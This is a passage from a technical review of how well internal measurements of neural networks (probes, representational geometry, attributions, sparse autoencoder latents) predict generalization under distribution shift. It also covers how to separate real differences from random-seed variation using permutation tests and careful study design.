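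Simulation differs from the probe in more than its choice of features, so these figures don't isolate the benefit of causal features. A cleaner comparison uses the same kind of probe at the causal location and at the last prompt token. Probing the causal location gave a higher AUROC on six of the ten shifts and made almost no difference on the other four. Causal features therefore help, but on the price task with lira signs they raised the AUROC only from 0.63 to 0.69, and the rest of the gain there came from the simulation.

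The two papers' results don't conflict because they address different questions. Within one model, the weights are fixed, but the usual mechanism may work on some inputs and fail on others, so an intermediate result that the answer depends on is a natural place to look for a failure. The 270 models differ in the mechanism that training produced, and any trace of that mechanism can be informative, including a side effect.

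The predictions also use different data. Li and colleagues predict how a model will generalize before it has processed any unfamiliar input. Huang and colleagues record the model's activations on unfamiliar input, so their method can flag a doubtful answer during use, but it can't choose between two models before anyone knows what the new inputs will look like.

Huang and colleagues also found that some representations in early layers had large causal effects on the answer but poorly predicted whether it was correct, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. For example, a model might read every price correctly and make all its mistakes when comparing them. Changing its internal representation of a price would change its answers, but checking that the representation is correct wouldn't reveal the mistakes.

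We do not yet know whether causal features are better for comparing models. A researcher could test this by measuring each head's causal effect on familiar inputs across a population of models like Li and colleagues', then checking whether the heads with large effects predict the behaviour of held-out models better than the other heads do.

### The geometry of image classifiers

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, made similar forecasts for image classifiers without looking for interpretable parts. They compare this to measuring cholesterol, which doctors used to assess heart disease risk before anyone understood the mechanism. They trained several architectures on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, varying the training settings and seeds. All the networks had test accuracies between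 88% and 95%. To measure generalization, they froze each network, trained a new final layer on photographs of other classes, and recorded its accuracy.

Their predictors describe the cloud of activations that each class forms in the layer before the output. Suppose someone projects these clouds onto randomly chosen directions. The smallest number of directions that still lets a linear classifier separate the classes at least half of the time is

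$$N_{\text{crit}}=\frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1+R^{-2})},$$

where $P$ is the number of classes and $R$ is the spread within each class. The effective dimension $D$ is roughly the number of directions of variation within a class that matter for separating it from others. The utility $\Psi$ runs from 0 to 1 and is low if the network has compressed a class more than separation requires.

Networks with a smaller $D$ or a smaller $\Psi$ did worse on new classes, even though a smaller $D$ makes the original classes easier to separate. Chou and colleagues attribute this to the networks relying on a narrow set of features specialized for the original classes. The pattern holds only for well-trained networks, since untrained ones have a very high effective dimension and generalize poorly.

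They then tried the markers on public networks trained on ImageNet. Each of 20 architectures came with an older and a newer set of weights, and the newer set always had higher ImageNet accuracy. The set with higher ImageNet accuracy performed better on new datasets in only 37% of comparisons. For the architectures where $D$ and $\Psi$ indicated the same set, that set performed better in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%.

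A rule that always picks the older weights is the more demanding baseline. According to the published results for each network, this rule would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons (67%), so the markers' advantage over the best simple rule is about 6 percentage points, not 36. The markers did much worse on the three vision transformers, where they were right in only 12 of 27 comparisons.

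The best baseline also depends on the kind of shift. When Chou and colleagues kept the original classes but corrupted the CIFAR-10 images with noise or brightness changes, ordinary test accuracy predicted performance best, though not in every case. The geometric pattern that worked for new classes did not hold for these corrupted images.

### Early evidence from agents

In 2020, researchers trained an early population of game-playing agents on CoinRun, with two agents for each of seven sets of levels. The sets ranged in size from 100 levels to 100,000. Every agent completed more than 99% of its training levels. On new levels, the agents trained on 100 levels succeeded about 63% of the time, and those trained on 100,000 succeeded about 99% of the time. Training scores were a misleading predictor of success on new levels, because the agents trained on 100 levels had the highest training scores.

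Two of the researchers then judged how many of the features in each network were interpretable, without being told how many levels it had trained on. They asked whether a feature consistently responded to the same objects, and whether its effect on the estimate of future reward made sense. The average share of interpretable features was 20% after training on 100 levels, 14% after 1,000 and 84% after 100,000. Interpretability and generalization both rose overall, but between 100 and 1,000 training levels, interpretability fell while success on new levels improved to 74%. The judgments were also subjective. For one agent, one researcher found 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other found 8.75%.

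The number of training levels was a better predictor than either judge, because every agent trained on more levels did better on new levels than every agent trained on fewer. Like the training settings in the bracket experiment, this number can be known without looking inside the network. Success on new levels doesn't rule out goal misgeneralization, since the coin was at the end of those levels too.

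### Robot policies

Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, studied simulated robot arms that open drawers, push buttons and perform similar tasks. They froze 15 image networks that other researchers had trained, and trained small control policies on top. Then they changed the lighting or textures, or added distracting objects.

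For the ten networks that were vision transformers, the best predictor of success under new conditions was how well the last layer's attention picked out objects in ordinary photographs. The measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the area where the attention map and the labelled object overlap by the total area they cover. Success under the original conditions was a less reliable predictor. For example, the success rate of one network's policies fell from 39.9% to 6.6% under the new conditions. Networks trained specifically for robotics did no better under the new conditions than ordinary ones.

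The result is striking because the photographs had nothing to do with the robot, but it rests on only ten networks. The comparison with other predictors is also uneven, because the correlations with ImageNet accuracy and with a preference for shape over texture left out three of the ten, including the one that fell to 6.6%. The networks also differed in their training data and methods, which could affect both attention and robustness. On a real robot, a network with a high attention score picked up a screwdriver in four of ten attempts, and one trained for robotics in none. *Object-centric* networks allow a more direct test of the idea because they are built to separate objects. *Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025) takes this approach and, as its title states, finds that it improves generalization.

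If researchers know what kind of change in the inputs to expect, a small direct test may predict generalization better than any internal measurement. In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) trained 11,520 policies for a robot finger on top of 240 frozen image networks. They also trained small networks to read facts such as the cube's position from each frozen network's output, and tested these on unfamiliar cube colours. The small networks' errors reliably predicted how well the robot policies would generalize, and this test took about a thousandth of the computation needed to train a policy to reach the cube. Forecasts from familiar inputs alone are most useful when researchers can't get examples of the changed inputs.

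Newer robot policies are often vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures what these models rely on by blurring random sets of image patches and recording how much the predicted action changes. A patch's score is the average squared change over the runs in which it was blurred. The nuisance mass ratio is the share of the highest-scoring patches that lie in irrelevant areas, such as the background. If 5 of the top 20 patches show the wall, the ratio is 0.25. Zhang and colleagues report that the ratio predicts how well policies generalize across a range of manipulation tasks.

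This is close to the forecast that a comparison of A and B needs, because it measures reliance by intervention and reduces it to one number per policy. However, the algorithm as published blurs many patches in each run, so a patch that the policy ignores gets credit whenever an important patch is blurred in the same run. Suppose an image has 100 patches, each run blurs half of them, and the action changes by 1 only if one particular patch is blurred. That patch scores 1, and each of the others scores about 0.5. The important patch and about nine irrelevant ones then make up the top 10% of the total score. A policy that relies on one small object could therefore get a high ratio even if it ignores the background. Subtracting the average change over all runs from every score would remove this effect.

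Other recent results suggest that no single number can rank robot policies for every situation, so a forecast has to specify the kind of shift. *Ego Guidance* (2026) compared policies trained to predict future images as encoded by six visual networks. Three of the policies averaged between 74.9% and 76.2% success across seven kinds of shift. But the DINOv2 policy did best with sensor noise and changed object layouts, while the Qwen-ViT policy did best with new lighting and backgrounds.

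Some changes in test conditions cause every policy in a comparison to fail. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) tested a robot policy before and after reinforcement learning. Both versions performed strongly under familiar conditions, but when two objects in the scene swapped places, both had a success rate of 0% on all five tasks. Their earlier scores did not indicate that both would fail, and a forecast of which version would do better could not have shown it either.

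## Separating a real difference from chance and other causes

Any two networks differ internally, even if the same code trained them on the same data. A difference in attributions can help explain a performance gap only if it is larger than the differences that come from changing the random seed. Researchers also have to rule out other differences between the policies that could account for the gap.

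### How far identical training can diverge

The best-known example is the set of 100 BERT copies that Ding and colleagues used to test similarity measures. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. On ordinary sentences, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. But when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

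Some failures did not depend on the seed. Given "the student was stopped by the doctor", nearly every copy inferred that the student had stopped the doctor, and no copy got more than 4% of such cases right.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data similar to the training data. These models may behave differently on other data, and an arbitrary choice such as the seed determines which one a developer gets. Across 50 copies of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings, the standard deviation was only 0.2 points, yet two copies gave different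 answers for 51% of the images on average. Many of these must have been two different wrong answers, since accuracy was only 26%, but similar accuracy is still weak evidence that two networks have learned the same thing.

D'Amour and colleagues also found that reliance on particular shortcuts can vary substantially between language models that differ only in their seeds. Such models are useful to compare because their training data and settings can't explain why one follows a shortcut and another doesn't.

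Results from different seeds sometimes fall into two separate groups. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) trained image networks to classify two shapes as same or different, then tested them on other kinds of object. The best vision transformer, trained on squiggles, had a median accuracy above 95% on all three unfamiliar kinds. But one of its five runs did substantially worse on all of them, as did two of five runs of the best ResNet. Both networks started from fixed pretrained weights, so the runs differed only in the order of the training images. If the true failure rate is one in five, a researcher who trains three runs will see no failure about half the time ($0.8^3=0.51$).

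The BERT copies also seem to form two groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a finding that copies that handle word order well and those that don't lie in separate basins of the training loss. An average over all 100 copies would describe few of them well.

Some of the spread between runs is noise from a limited test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on the same task. Across runs, the smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on unlimited data of the same kind. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. A one-point gap between two runs of the smaller model would probably shrink on a new test set, so there may be little difference to explain by comparing their internals.

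### Seeds and internal features

How much the seed changes attributions depends on the network. Saliency maps were very similar across seeds in Guo and colleagues' Atari agents, but attention varied enormously across seeds in Konda's transformers.

Attention heads are also hard to compare across seeds because a head's number doesn't determine what it does. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) studies how language models work out the meaning of ambiguous words. In the smallest Pythia model, head 2 in layer 3 attends strongly from "lamb" to a word that settles its meaning, such as "marinated". Heads in the same layer start out interchangeable, so with another seed a different head may attend this way. Averaging head 2 over several runs could then hide a mechanism that every run has. It is safer to identify the head in each run by what it attends to. The paper repeats its analysis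 of how the heads develop on all of this model's available seeds.

The latents a sparse autoencoder learns depend partly on the random seed used to train it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations, changing only the seed. They matched the latents one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For a layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% of the 131,000 latents were shared. For Pythia-160M, 42% of the 33,000 latents were shared. When they compared nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight. Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret, so a clear description doesn't show that a latent will reappear under a different seed.

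Suppose a researcher trains one autoencoder on model A and another on model B, then lists the latents found only in B. At the rate for Llama, 70% of B's latents would be on the list even if A and B were the same model. A crosscoder avoids this error because it learns one set of latents for both models, but its results can also vary with the seed.

The unstable latents may matter less than you would expect from their number. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappears. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of runs, but many reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. Removing the stable latents damaged reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They chose that ratio to compensate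 for the unstable latents being active less often.

Together, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but each autoencoder divided that region along different axes. If a latent seems to exist only in B, it makes sense to retrain the autoencoder a few times and see whether the latent returns. If it doesn't, the region as a whole may still differ between the models, and a researcher can compare that instead.

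### Returns in reinforcement learning

Seeds can also create an apparent performance gap between agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of one algorithm on a simulated running robot, identical except for their seeds. The researchers split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016. That p-value is probably too small, because the test covered all of training and successive points on a learning curve aren't independent. Still, a reader who saw only the two curves would have tried to explain a difference that was caused only by the seeds.

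*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that none of the papers in one review of the field had used more than five runs per algorithm. Returns often have a long tail of bad runs that small samples miss. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used 250 runs per setting and found that DQN's returns were often skewed or had two peaks. In a lunar landing task, three runs would most likely all come from the peak with good returns, which would make an unstable algorithm look reliable.

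A single trained agent's score also varies from game to game, as *Let's Play Again* (2019) found for Atari. Playing more games gives a better estimate of that agent's average score, but doesn't show how an agent trained with a different seed would score.

### The permutation test

Training several policies with each method makes it possible to check whether the difference between the methods is large compared with the variation within each. A permutation test can do this without assuming that the results follow a bell curve.

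Suppose a researcher trains four agents on the coin game with a marker that is always correct and four with a marker that is sometimes wrong. The table gives invented values for the marker's share of each agent's attribution profile.

| Marker in training | Marker's share in each run | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 0.30, 0.35, 0.42, 0.51 | 0.395 |
| Sometimes wrong | 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.33 | 0.200 |

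The means differ by 0.195. If the training method had no effect, all 35 ways of splitting these eight numbers into two groups of four would be equally likely. Only one other split, which exchanges 0.30 and 0.33, gives a difference at least as large, so the p-value is $2/35=0.057$. If the two groups hadn't overlapped, it would have been $1/35=0.029$.

The number of runs sets a limit on how small the p-value can be. An unsigned difference or distance stays the same when the two groups trade names, so with $n$ runs per group the number of distinct splits and the smallest possible p-value are

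$$N=\frac12\binom{2n}{n},\qquad p_{\min}=\frac1N.$$

| Runs per group | Distinct splits | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 126 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 0.00001 |

With three runs per group, a two-sided permutation test cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05, however far apart the groups are. A researcher who predicted the direction of the difference in advance can use a one-sided test, whose minimum p-value is exactly 0.05 because there are 20 ways to split six runs into two groups of three. Beylier and colleagues had three agents for each replay buffer size, so a two-sided test of any two sizes could not have given a p-value below 0.1. A single test for a trend across all four sizes could have given a much smaller one, because there are 369,600 ways to assign the twelve agents to the four sizes.

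The test has to shuffle whole runs, because a thousand frames from each of three agents are still only three independent results per method. Shuffling frames would make almost any difference look significant. Shuffling test examples is appropriate for checking whether particular finished models really differ or only appear to because the test is small. D'Amour and colleagues did this with ten models that classify skin conditions, whose accuracy varied more for some skin types than for others. The variation was larger than chance would usually produce for one type with 798 photographs (p = 0.03), but not for another with 437 (p = 0.29).

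With one run per training method, a researcher can't test whether the methods differ, because there is only one way to split two runs into two groups. This is usual for large language models, which cost too much to train ten times. With enough test episodes, the researcher can still establish that this A outperforms this B, and that flipping the marker changes B's actions but not A's. That is enough for a developer choosing between two finished models, but it doesn't show that A's training method would produce another policy like A.

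### Settings that come as a package

A permutation test can show that two groups differ, but not which of the differences between their training methods is responsible. Beylier and colleagues found that four algorithms had clearly distinct attribution profiles, but they defined an algorithm as a learning rule together with its usual settings. QR-DQN, for example, trained on batches twice as large as DQN's, with half the learning rate, and PPO and A2C discounted future rewards at different rates. The learning rule might therefore account for only part of the difference between the profiles.

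Training every combination of settings separates the effects of settings that are usually changed together. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* to find out why larger sparse autoencoders have less reliable latents. They measured reliability as the chance that a latent stays active when someone paraphrases the text. For rare latents, it fell from 0.650 to 0.585 as the autoencoders grew. But developers usually increase both the total number of latents and the number allowed to be active at once. Huang and colleagues combined three values of each setting, with three seeds per combination. Raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128 lowered the average from 0.645 to 0.497, while averages for the three total sizes stayed between 0.570 and 0.589. The drop therefore came from the number of active latents, though researchers who only scaled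 both settings together would probably have attributed it to size.

### Unequal skill

Attribution profiles change as an agent learns, so two agents can have different profiles just because one is further along. In Beylier and colleagues' Breakout experiments, agents trained with each of the four algorithms shifted their attention from the bricks and the score to the ball and paddle early in training, before their returns had noticeably improved. Comparing an early agent with a later one would show a large difference in their profiles that has nothing to do with the algorithm.

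This could matter for the simulated arm agents, because those trained with moving buttons attended more to the buttons but scored far lower. Their scores also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12.0, compared with 0.25 for the agents trained with fixed buttons. Some of the agents trained with moving buttons may have looked at the buttons because they had not yet learned to press them.

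Comparing agents at points in training where their scores are equal isn't enough to control for skill here, because the two groups had different tasks and the same score may mean different levels of skill. A better check would be to test every agent with both fixed and moving buttons, then see whether agents from the two groups with similar skill on both tests still have different profiles. If the groups have no agents that match this way, the data can't separate skill from the effect of moving the buttons.

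### Many features at once

Pythia-410M has 384 attention heads. If a researcher tests each one for a difference between two groups of models, about 19 will pass at the 0.05 level by chance. Rivière and Trott used a false-discovery-rate correction to deal with this when they looked for heads whose attention rose along with the model's grasp of ambiguous words. The standard version sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $i$ for which

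$$p_{(i)}\le\frac{0.05\,i}{m},$$

and accepts the first $i$ features. This aims to keep the expected share of false discoveries among them below 5%.

The correction doesn't work well with a handful of runs. With five per group, even a head that separates the groups perfectly has a p-value of 0.008, so at least 61 of the 384 heads would have to separate them perfectly before any counted as significant. Instead, the researcher can compute every feature's difference in each of the 126 splits, divide it by that feature's usual spread, and keep only the largest value from each split. The researcher then compares the largest real difference with these values. A single strong feature can reach p = 0.008 this way, however many others were tested. Features must correspond across runs, which is easy for labelled objects and harder for heads.

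Neither correction helps if the data points aren't independent. Rivière and Trott ran their regressions on successive checkpoints from one training run, in which almost everything that develops steadily will correlate, so they also checked the heads in other ways, including changing the sentences and disabling the heads. In the smallest model, the heads often stopped attending to the right word when its position or part of speech changed, but disabling them still clearly impaired performance on the original kind of sentence.

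*Let's Play Again* points out that choosing the best of many seeds creates the same problem as testing many features. The best seed's score is partly due to luck, and so is any unusual feature that seems to explain it.

### Programs and neural networks

For several years, researchers reported that policies written as short programs generalized better than neural networks. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) repeats the main comparisons and traces much of the gap to training details. A 2026 version, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, reaches the same conclusion.

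One comparison used a car-racing simulator. The original networks drove the training tracks faster than the programs but crashed on every new track. Their reward at each moment was

$$\beta V\cos\theta-|V\sin\theta|-V|d|,$$

where $V$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ is its angle to the track, $d$ is its distance from the centre line and $\beta$ is 1. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs survived because they drove slowly, so they trained new networks with $\beta=0.5$, which gives less weight to speed. Of the networks that learned to finish the easier training track, 76% also finished one new track and 69% another. All the networks that learned the harder track finished both of its test tracks.

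Those percentages exclude the networks that never learned to finish their training track. Only 13 of 30 networks learned to finish the easier track, and 4 of 15 learned to finish the harder one. When the failures are counted, about a third of the networks trained on the easier track could finish its first test track. The result shows that networks can generalize here, but it doesn't show that training them is as reliable as writing programs, which was tried in only three runs.

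In a grid world called Karel, the programs could sense only the neighbouring cells, while one type of network saw the whole grid. That network scored almost zero when the grid grew to 100 by 100. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simpler network only the neighbouring cells and its own last action, and it got a perfect score on the large grid in four of five tasks, compared with two for the programs. An older network with a memory also saw only the neighbouring cells but still did badly, so limiting the input wasn't enough without the simpler design.

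The researchers had given the original policies different inputs, so the network could rely on distant cells and the program could not. An attribution method would have found this real difference, but the finding would not have shown that being a network makes a policy rely on distant cells.

A difference due to chance can easily look like an advantage. In a parking task, two of 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, while none of 15 networks did. If two successes were assigned at random among the 45 policies, both would go to programs 44% of the time. On average, the networks solved slightly more test cases than the programs, 18% against 16%.

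*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* proposes asking whether a kind of policy can represent a solution that generalizes and whether the training method can find it, instead of asking whether the policy is a program or a network. In the cases it covers, both programs and networks could represent such a solution, but the networks needed different training to find it.

### A study design

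Suppose a developer suspects that occasional wrong markers in training make agents rely less on the marker, and that this explains why they do better on new levels. A study could test the suspicion as follows:

1. Write down the prediction, the test levels, the attribution method and the list of labelled objects before training any agents.
2. Train ten agents with a marker that is always correct and ten with a marker that is sometimes wrong. Give each agent its own seed, and report every run, including those that fail to learn.
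3. Keep all other settings the same. If another setting has to change too, train agents with every combination of the two.
4. Record each agent's return on both kinds of training level throughout training. If one group is more skilled, repeat the comparison at checkpoints where the groups' returns match on both kinds.
5. Compute all the profiles on one pool of states, half from each group's play, and repeat the calculation with a second attribution method.
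6. Run a permutation test that shuffles whole agents and uses the largest difference across all objects. Report the size of each difference and the spread within each group as well as the p-value.
7. Flip the marker and record how often each agent's action changes. As a control, change an equally large object that should make no difference.
8. Blank the marker signal inside the agents and measure their returns again on levels with a wrong marker. If reliance on the marker causes the gap between the groups, the gap should shrink.
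9. Train new agents with new seeds, and use their profiles to predict their returns on new levels before running them. Check the predictions within each group separately. The training method alone may predict which group does better, as the training settings did for the bracket models, but it can't predict which of ten identically trained agents will fail.
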